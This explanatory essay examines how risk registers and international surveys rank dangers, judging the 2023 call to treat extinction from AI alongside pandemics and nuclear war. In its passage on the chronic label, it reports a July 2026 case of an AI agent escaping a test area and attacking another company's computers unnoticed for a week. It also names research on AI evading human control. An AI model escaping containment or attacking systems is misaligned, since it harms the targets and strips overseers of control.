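# How international risk priorities are set, and the case for ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war

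## What the 2023 statement asked for and what makes a risk a global priority

Governments and international bodies know of more large dangers than they can prepare for at once, so they list them, estimate how likely and how harmful each one would be, and put money, laws and diplomatic effort into some ahead of others. People call a danger a global priority when many countries rank it near the top. Nuclear war has been one for most of the time since 1945, and pandemics have been treated as one more firmly since COVID-19. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate. The best-known call to make it a global priority came on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers, company heads and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement.

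### The sentence and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023 and collected the signatures. The statement is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

In a short preamble, the Center said it published the statement because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and it wanted to make that easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it too. Researchers who worry in private and think few colleagues do have a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of names removes that reason. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described the statement to the New York Times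 as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then shared their worries only privately (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the day of release, added a more political hope of "focusing public and international attention" on the issue.

Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. The Center for AI Safety checked each one by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, head the list. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several Chinese academics signed too, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University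 and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

People who had spent their careers on the older dangers also signed. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Allison Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Andy Weber had run the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. The longer list on the Center for AI Safety's page also includes Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. For the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, these signatories arguably matter more than the company heads because they know at first hand what it takes to manage such a risk. However, their signatures don't show why they agreed with the statement.

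No leader of Meta signed the statement, and neither did Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI research at the time, who had shared a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio. Critics disputed both the threat and the signatories' motives. But the concern has lasted. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field backed a new warning of this kind in September 2026.

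### The terms

To judge the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, readers need definitions of two of its terms, "extinction" and "societal-scale", and of a few terms that risk officials use every day.

A societal-scale risk is one whose harm would reach whole societies, not only particular people, firms or places. A week-long power cut across an entire country would qualify, but a kitchen fire would not, however bad it is for the family.

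A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm to people across the world, up to and including human extinction. The week-long power cut falls short of this because neighbouring countries still have power and can send help. A pandemic several times deadlier than COVID-19 would qualify because every country would need help at the same time. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in an assessment for the research institute RAND, use the term for incidents grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at a global scale. The *UN Global Risk Report 2024* sets a lower bar for the term "global risk", which it defines as an event or condition with a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems. That definition includes slow problems such as pollution.

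Extinction risk is the part of a catastrophic risk in which no humans survive. The familiar example is the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A smaller asteroid that ruined a year's harvests worldwide might kill a great many people, but some would survive, so it would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. In US law, "existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Some philosophers use the phrase more broadly, to include any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

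Likelihood is the estimated chance that a defined event happens within a stated period. The same risk has a higher likelihood over a longer period. If a house by a river has a 10% chance of flooding in every five-year period, independent of the others, its chance of flooding at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. British officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

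Impact is the estimated harm if the event happens, scored on a fixed scale. For the house by the river, a damp carpet might score 1 and a collapsed wall 5. The UK government also scores impact from 1 to 5, and it considers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order. Likelihood and impact are judged separately, so a person can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still give that outcome the highest impact score on any scale.

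### A close reading

The signatories used the word "extinction" only for AI. They compared this most extreme outcome with pandemics and nuclear war, which vary widely in severity. Most such events, including the ones that governments plan for, leave nearly everyone alive. British planners prepare for a severe pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, but that is far short of extinction. Nuclear war fits this pattern less clearly. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) covers a Lancet study that treats nuclear war, along with malicious use of AI, as an extinction threat this century, though one of low likelihood.

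That mismatch lets people with quite different views agree to the statement. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after the release that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons belong "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously without panic, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His reading may not be common among the hundreds of signatories, but it shows that the number of names is not a count of people who expect, or even seriously fear, the end of humanity. By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety had made its own emphasis plainer by retitling the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, with the sentence itself unchanged.

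The phrase "alongside other" classes extinction from AI as a societal-scale risk, but does not imply that all such risks are equally likely or harmful. Some of the publicity went further than the text. The Center's own press release carried the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article put AI "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

The narrower claim, that AI belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, was not new. A 2022 US Senate bill had already grouped severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes with threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The bill described such threats as coming "with varying likelihood", a qualification the 2023 statement left unstated. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks published a few weeks after the statement, Critch (2023) inferred from it that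 if extinction from AI deserves such priority, AI catastrophes short of extinction also deserve serious concern.

The statement does not define "priority" by a sum of money, a rank or a date, and its supporters used different comparisons to describe the effort they wanted. In the press release, Hendrycks cited the world's cooperation on nuclear war and called for "the same level of effort" on AI. Schneier compared it to the effort that goes into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". Someone who wanted a few million dollars for research and someone who wanted a treaty with inspectors could both have signed sincerely.

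The statement also contains no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of its release that it gave no details of what the risks were, how severe they might be, how to reduce them or who should do so. Hendrycks left the remedies out on purpose. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies. Several signatories did have remedies in mind. Altman, for example, had that same month backed government licences for the makers of large AI models and an international agency similar to the one for nuclear energy.

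Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had made a more specific request in an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading AI companies. The heads of three of those companies signed the vaguer one-sentence statement in May. Its brevity probably helped persuade them, but the statement contained no commitment they could be held to.

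### Four tests of a priority

The statement includes no measure of whether governments have done what it called for, but four other kinds of evidence can be used to judge this.

Official rankings are the easiest to look up, because many governments publish a register of the dangers they plan for, with a score for each. The British register gives a new pandemic the maximum impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which stands for a 5–25% chance. Internationally, the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* ranks risks by importance, with inaction on climate change at the top. It also lists "global vulnerabilities", important risks for which the world is poorly prepared, including a new pandemic and negative outcomes of AI. The report came out on 3 July 2025 and draws on more than 1,000 survey responses, according to The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and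 Biorisk Vulnerabilities*. This kind of ranking records the opinions of informed people, and nobody is obliged to act on it.

Leaders show their attention to a risk in speeches and summit agendas. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named loss of control over AI among humanity's current existential threats, according to Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. But attention is easy to give and doesn't last. That month, national leaders at the UN also raised the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

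Binding duties are harder to establish and harder to abandon. The test is whether a law or treaty requires a named party to do something specific, and what happens if that party fails. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them and must accept inspections. The content of the duty also matters, because a duty to study a danger is much weaker than a duty to reduce it. Congress created a duty of the weaker kind in 2022 when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the US Secretary of Homeland Security to have such risks assessed and led to the assessment by Willis and colleagues.

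The last sign of priority, and perhaps the most telling, is how much money and staff a risk receives, because governments have to choose between risks when they set a budget but not when they make a speech. The useful figures are how much a government has spent, rather than pledged, and how many people work on the risk full-time. If a ministry calls a risk grave but assigns only two officials to it, the risk is not a priority in practice.

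A risk can pass one of these tests and fail another, partly because civil servants draw up the registers, politicians make the speeches, legislatures pass the laws and finance ministries release the funds. In Britain, for example, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the 2023 statement within days and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the next national register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, the minister Dan Jarvis replied in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a pressure that builds over years, as opposed to an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response.

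The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared that July with 87 standalone risks. Officials still class AI as a chronic risk and assess it by a separate method, so AI itself has no scores to compare with the pandemic's 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. They do track how AI worsens other risks in the register, especially cyber attacks. AI had gained leaders' attention within days of the 2023 statement, but three years later it was still not in the main ranking.

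### The steps

Priority-setting has six steps. Officials list the risks, estimate how likely each one is, and rank them by likelihood and harm. Governments then decide how much effort each risk deserves, win the agreement of other states, and build institutions to do the work. In practice the order is looser, and after a frightening event governments can go straight to seeking agreement with other states. But if officials leave a risk off the list, nobody estimates, ranks or funds it.

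## Choosing which risks go on the list

Risk lists are usually cut down from a much longer list of candidates. The staff behind the first UN Global Risk Report drew over 100 candidates from more than 40 existing risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups. Researchers at the University of Denver then defined each risk, read the research on its causes and effects, estimated how likely it was to happen by 2050 and considered how much harm it would do. A risk stayed on the list if it had a more than negligible chance of happening and would significantly harm both people and ecosystems. More than 20 specialists from UN bodies reviewed the shorter list, and two committees of senior officials approved the final 28, according to the United Nations.

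Because the candidates came from earlier lists, a risk missing from those lists could be added only if someone raised it during the process. The United Nations told survey respondents that its set of 28 risks was "not intended to be comprehensive", and it let them propose others at the end of the questionnaire. But when it asked which five risks most deserved international action, respondents could choose only from the 28.

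The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, also runs a survey about a fixed list of risks. The survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covered 33 risks that the Forum had chosen in advance. The only change from the year before was a new name for one of them, "cyber insecurity". The Forum keeps the list steady so that readers can compare results from year to year. As a result, a new danger may wait years to be added, although respondents can nominate risks they think are missing.

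In Britain, government departments consult experts and put forward risks that would have a substantial impact on the whole country. These go into a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that officials choose a representative range of risks, rather than trying to name every danger, and prepare for the consequences that many dangers share, such as mass casualties or the loss of a critical service. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without mains power can do so whatever caused the power cut. So a risk's absence from the register doesn't show that officials think it harmless.

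Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the 2026 edition, several of which followed events that had already happened. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the water sector. Learning from past events is sensible, but the case for listing a danger that has never happened has to rest on argument alone.

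### Events and trends

Anyone compiling a list of risks has to decide what counts as one item. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. It separates these from "structural forces", long-term shifts such as ageing populations or faster technological change, which it regards as influences on risks rather than risks themselves.

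Climate change shows how much this choice matters. The Forum classes it as a structural force. The UN list has an entry for "inaction on climate change" by governments and other organisations. Britain classes it as a chronic risk and keeps it off the main register, which has separate entries for the floods and heatwaves that climate change makes more likely.

Emergency planners have good reason to prefer listing events rather than trends. They can write a scenario for a flood, give it a time window and work out how many boats and beds they would need. They can't do the same for a trend, because the emergency has no clear start date. But a list made up only of events hides any cause that several of them share. A reader would see floods, wildfires and heatwaves as separate problems and might not notice that climate change is making all of them worse.

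AI can cause harm through a gradual trend, such as the slow takeover of office work, or through a sudden event, such as an AI system disabling a power grid. Grid operators need a plan for that kind of event.

### One country or the whole world

When British officials score a risk, they mainly count harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad. The score for "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" therefore mostly reflects how a distant nuclear exchange would affect Britain. Officials also count damage to international relations and international law.

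A national government answers to its own people and has most of its resources at home, which is a reason to keep a national list. But a list that counts only harm to a country's own people undercounts dangers that would reach everyone, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population. If a British measure made a worldwide catastrophe less likely, more than 99% of the people it protected would live elsewhere, and a purely national count would leave them out. Every other country would undercount in the same way. The UN and the Forum avoid the problem by asking about harm to the world, though nobody has to act on their lists.

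### How finely to divide

The UN list has separate entries for "new pandemic" and "biorisks", meaning disease outbreaks of natural, accidental or deliberate origin. It also lists "weapons of mass destruction" separately from "large-scale war". These categories overlap, so a deliberately released plague could fall under pandemics, biorisks or weapons of mass destruction. But AI shares a single entry with all other "frontier technologies".

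In its survey results, the World Economic Forum divides risks almost the other way round. It puts biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and hazards in one entry and lists AI separately from other frontier technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, covers only five dangers. They include AI in military decision-making and asteroids, but not pandemics.

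| List | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 28 risks | One entry, shared with other frontier technologies | "New pandemic"; also "biorisks" | "Weapons of mass destruction"; also "large-scale war" |
| World Economic Forum, 33 risks | An entry of its own | "Infectious diseases" | One entry, shared with biological and chemical weapons and hazards |
| UK government, 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios | No entry of its own; chronic risk, assessed elsewhere | "Pandemic"; also "outbreak of emerging infectious disease" | "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" |
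| Global Challenges Foundation, 5 risks | Military decision-making only | None | "Weapons of mass destruction" |

These divisions can change the results of a survey. Suppose a survey asks each person to name the one risk most likely to cause a crisis, and 12% choose disease when it is a single entry. If disease is split into two entries and the votes divide evenly, each gets 6% and ranks below an undivided risk with 8%. The Forum asks a question of this kind. Both organisations also ask people to rate each risk separately, and splitting a risk doesn't cause this problem there. It can even make disease more prominent, because disease then takes up two lines in the results. The UN report, for example, lists new pandemic and biorisks separately among its 11 "global vulnerabilities".

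When a list combines different risks in one entry, respondents have to give them a single score. Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey ranked AI fifth and other frontier technologies 25th over a ten-year horizon. The UN survey combined the two, so a respondent with the same views would have had to give them one score.

The UN's definition of its AI entry gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of harm, but doesn't mention loss of control or extinction. Some of those harms also have their own entries, so a respondent who worried about AI-generated propaganda could have recorded that under "mis- and disinformation", which came third. The AI entry's rank of 17th is therefore a poor measure of how much respondents feared AI, and especially of how much they feared extinction from it.

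British officials split a risk into separate scenarios when the scenarios would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. Flooding from the sea, from rivers and from heavy rain are therefore three scenarios, since a sea wall doesn't prevent flooding from a blocked drain. By the same rule, AI would probably need several entries, because retraining people who lose their jobs has little in common with stopping an AI system that is attacking a hospital's computers.

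### The extreme cases

For each entry in the register, British officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This keeps plans in proportion, because officials could imagine almost any hazard ending in the collapse of society but could not afford to prepare for that every time.

Leaving out rare, extreme cases can mean leaving out most of the expected harm. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people in 99 outbreaks out of 100 and 10 million in the other one. The average is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000, or about 110,000 deaths per outbreak. A planner who ignored the rare outbreak would miss more than 90% of those expected deaths.

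Extinction is an extreme case of this kind, whatever its cause. The 2023 statement asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a priority, but the British method is likely to exclude extinction from pandemics and nuclear war too. The published nuclear entry also excludes wars that involve Britain or its allies, and officials keep some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

Even when a risk is on the list, its scenario can describe the wrong kind of event. Before 2023, the register included pandemics, but its scenario assumed an illness like influenza, on the reasoning that plans for flu would largely work for other airborne diseases. After COVID-19, the UK government accepted in a policy paper that it "was not as prepared as it should have been". Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to its yearly resilience report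 (UK government, 2026).

### Where Britain puts AI

Until 2020 the register included chronic risks. Officials then dropped them from the classified assessment and later from the public register. In the 2023 edition, the UK government said the change would make the register easier to use for people who respond to emergencies, and it promised a separate process for long-term challenges.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks, from climate change and antimicrobial resistance to skills shortages. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it. They dropped scores for likelihood and impact because they thought scoring worked badly for long-lasting, system-wide problems. Instead, they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

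The AI entry runs to four pages and concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It describes biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud, child abuse images and cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. It predicts that AI will disrupt some kinds of work and perhaps shrink the tax base. Its longer-term uncertainties include an AI arms race that would make global agreement harder to reach. A diagram at the end links AI to acute risks, with a note that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons. The entry also warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it does not mention loss of control.

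In a February 2026 answer for the Cabinet Office, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the science department keeps its own AI risk register. He said it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say what happens in those scenarios, how likely officials think they are or who would take charge if one occurred.

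The science department was asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, answered on 5 March that many experts take the possibility seriously. He pointed to work at the AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models, on whether AI systems could evade human control and how inclined they are to act against their developers' intentions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. This work may help prevent a loss of control, but Narayan named no mechanism for coordinating departments if one occurred.

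The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is also a specialist register alongside the national one. It includes a reasonable worst-case scenario for every risk it covers, and it is public, so hospitals and outside scientists can read it. By contrast, Jarvis's answer shows outsiders that the science department has thought about loss of control, but not whether its scenarios are any good.

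### What a place on the matrix brings

Officials plot each acute risk on a grid, called the risk matrix, by its likelihood and impact. Pandemics and nuclear miscalculation are both on it. Adding a risk to the matrix leads to a good deal of routine work.

Smyth (2025), in *Department of Health and Social Care*, told Parliament that every risk in the register has a risk owner in a lead government department. That department assesses the risk and must make sure there are plans for the emergency and the recovery. In its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK government described how departments would work together in a national power cut. The energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, other departments would look after their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them.

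The owner also has to produce a scenario, which panels of outside experts then challenge. Officials use the scenario to work out what capabilities responders would need. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local bodies, use the classified assessment in their planning. A shared scenario also gives people something to rehearse. The government recently held its largest ever pandemic exercise, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold one for the AI entry, which is officially named "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence".

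The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has an essay on each risk's present state and possible futures, with examples of policies that might help. It warns that these examples "may not represent current government policy". It also offers organisations a method for running workshops, and a new edition is planned before the end of this Parliament.

The owners of acute risks have one firmer obligation. The UK government says they must show, at every update of the register, how chronic risks such as AI worsen the events they are responsible for. The officials who oversee the risks of cyber and biological attacks therefore have to consider AI, but the obligation does not require anyone to consider harms from AI that fall outside the listed risks.

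### The case for and against the chronic label

Many of the harms people fear from AI would take forms the register already covers. If criminals use AI to shut down a water company, that is a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which already has an entry. A separate AI entry would count the same disaster twice and would help responders little, since they have to get clean water to people whether or not the attacker used AI. For slower harms such as lost jobs or declining trust, the remedies are laws, research and training, and an emergency plan would add little. The label also doesn't imply that a risk is minor. Climate change has the same label, and few people think the British government regards climate change as trivial.

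The official argument about method is weaker. Officials say that likelihood scores suit chronic risks badly, which is surely right for AI as a whole, because nobody can give the probability of "artificial intelligence". But someone could try to estimate the probability that an AI system escapes its developer's control and disrupts essential services within two years. The register can include such a rough estimate because each score comes with a confidence rating. Its matrix already includes nuclear miscalculation, even though no nuclear war has happened between two nuclear-armed states.

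Officials already list other subjects as both chronic and acute risks. They treat changes in terrorism and cyber threats as chronic risks, and particular attacks as acute ones. Animal disease also appears in both documents. The 2025 register described AI as having implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", although both of its examples, misinformation and lost competitiveness, develop slowly.

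In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a secure test area and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Hugging Face contained it, and the harm was nowhere near national scale. But the incident was sudden and needed an immediate response, which is how officials define an acute risk.

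It also fits awkwardly into the existing cyber entries. British officials estimate the likelihood of a malicious attack by weighing the attackers' intent, their capability and the weakness of the target. In this case, no human attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Officials could treat such an escape as an accident instead, but they rely on data and modelling to assess accidents, and there have been few escapes to learn from. The people who watch hostile states and the people who watch for equipment failures could both miss the danger.

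Outside government, pressure for change has grown. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined how ready the country was for AI-related security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports its warning that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, was growing as AI became more powerful and more widely used. By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign to have superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. Such recognition could be as little as a sentence in a speech, whereas an entry in the National Security Risk Assessment would do more because the government plans for every risk in it.

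On balance, the chronic label suits AI's effects on work, trust and the economy, but it is a poor fit for loss of control. Officials could keep the present entry and add one acute scenario for an AI system that its developer can no longer stop. Adding it would not require them to take a view about extinction, but it would require a department to decide in advance who does what.

### How other governments list AI

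The United States has more than one official list. One is the Annual Threat Assessment, which gives its intelligence agencies' agreed view of threats to the country and its interests. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 6.2* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition puts transnational organised crime at the top of the threats to the homeland and warns that other states are modernising their nuclear weapons. Duley's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* notes that the edition also discusses AI and quantum computing. Intelligence agencies mostly study people and states that might harm the country, so an accident at an American AI company would be an odd fit for their list.

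In the assessment of global catastrophic risks that Congress ordered in 2022, Willis and colleagues listed AI separately, alongside dangers such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and severe climate change. That is close to the grouping in the 2023 statement. The two American documents differ because they were meant to list different things, and only the intelligence assessment comes out every year.

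China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security risks alongside pandemics and cyber attacks. This treats AI as more of an acute risk than Britain does, though listing a risk is much less than working out a scenario for it. The European Union is at an earlier stage. In its preparedness strategy of March 2025, it promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats for the whole bloc by the end of 2026, and it faces the same choices about what to count as one risk and how far to include extreme scenarios.

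## Estimating how likely each risk is

After listing a risk, officials estimate how likely it is. The evidence differs greatly among the three dangers in the 2023 statement. Pandemics recur, so researchers can count them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but specialists can judge how close each crisis or false alarm since then came to disaster. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so estimates of that risk rest on forecasts and on tests of what AI systems can do.

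### Five bands and two windows

British officials sort likelihoods into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Risks in each band are about five times as likely as those in the band below, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), so one chart can show both very rare and fairly common events. The top band starts at 25% because every risk in the UK's risk register is fairly unlikely.

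Officials apply these bands to a five-year period, or to two years for malicious acts. The UK government's *About the National Risk Register* explains that officials lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards because they can assess those risks with confidence further ahead.

A longer window alone can move a risk up a band. Suppose an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening at least once is 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%, over two years (band 3) and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, over five years (band 4). A cyber attack and an equipment failure that are equally likely in any given year can therefore get different scores. Classifying an escape like that of OpenAI's agent in July 2026 as an attack rather than an accident could change its band.

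Each score comes with a confidence rating, which can allow for a lot of doubt. The UK Health Security Agency uses a similar method in its own register, and draws arrows from each score to show how far off it might be. When confidence is low, the arrow crosses two bands, so a risk in the middle band with low confidence in both directions could belong anywhere on the scale.

### Counting pandemics

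Four influenza pandemics have occurred in the past 100 years, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). If pandemics arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Adding COVID-19 to the count raises the chance to 22%. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band that British officials assign to their pandemic scenario.

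However, that scenario is severe, and some of those influenza pandemics were fairly mild. A stricter count might include only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, both of which the Agency describes as catastrophic. Two events in about 108 years give a 9% chance over five years, which is still in the same band, so people who disagree about which pandemics to count can still agree on the score.

Estimating a risk by counting past cases means assuming that the future will resemble the past. More travel could make pandemics more frequent, and better vaccines could make them less so, so the Agency combines the historical record with modelling and expert judgement. The record is least useful for the most extreme cases. No pandemic in the past century killed a tenth of humanity, and an engineered pathogen has never caused one.

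The Agency did not score "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, because it thought its method unsuitable for "an entirely hypothetical threat". But the officials who produce the national register applied their pandemic score of 5–25% to Disease X. The British government has no settled rule against estimating the likelihood of something that has not happened yet.

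### Nuclear war: near misses and judgement

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance were 5% a year, the probability of going eighty years without one would be less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰), so a risk that high looks doubtful. But the probability would be 45% at a risk of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1% a year, so the record is compatible with annual risks that differ by at least a factor of ten.

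Near misses provide some evidence of how likely nuclear war is. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An analyst can break such an event into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once in twenty years, officers believe one in ten of these alarms, and leaders who are told of an attack launch their own missiles one time in five. The annual chance of war by this route is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. Only the false-alarm rate could come from records. The other two numbers are judgements, and doubling either one doubles the result. Some people also take near misses as proof that the world has been lucky, while others take them as proof that the safeguards work.

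In 2019 the US Congress ordered a review of how the government assesses nuclear risks. A National Academies committee heard from officials in classified meetings over seven months. It found many analyses of narrow questions, such as what an adversary intends or how much damage a weapon would do, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war (*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2024).

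Officials told the National Academies committee that they often rely on "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", meaning that senior people read the intelligence and form a view. Others plan around the worst case or the most likely one. The National Academies warned that both habits leave gaps. American intelligence agencies study what adversaries want and can do, but not how they would respond to American plans. Officials could therefore miss the risk of a war that neither side wanted, in which each reacted to the other's last move.

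One of the few exceptions is an assessment by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Its staff update their judgement of the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary every day. The commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary, and the president received a direct briefing at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis. But the assessment is qualitative and excludes accidental launches, so it would not cover a false alarm like the one in 1983. The committee also found that other agencies either did not know about this work or dismissed it.

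Most of the published probabilities therefore come from outside government. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics and mostly within two years. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

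British officials put nuclear miscalculation in the 1–5% band. The UK government's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes their scenario, a limited exchange between two other states after one misreads the other's intentions. A mistaken launch is neither an ordinary accident nor simple malice, so it is unclear which time window applies. The band implies a chance of about 0.2–1% a year if the window is five years, or 0.5–2.5% if it is two. Both ranges are mostly above the specialists' figure, although a limited exchange might kill fewer than 10 million people.

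### Asking AI researchers

The most widely quoted figure for AI comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The question about extinction had several wordings, and each went to only some of the respondents. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

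In one version of the question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few very high answers can produce a gap like that. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. Reporting the mean instead of the median makes the typical researcher sound about three times as worried.

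The 5% can't be compared with a five-year score from the British register, because the question had no end date and covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Researchers who worry about AI might also have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question in 2026. Two years of rapid progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

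Being an expert in AI also doesn't make someone an expert in its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. It illustrates the range of opinion with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The survey sorted respondents into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they might not be able to control. Surveying more people is unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

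### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to compare the three risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, among them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and good arguments.

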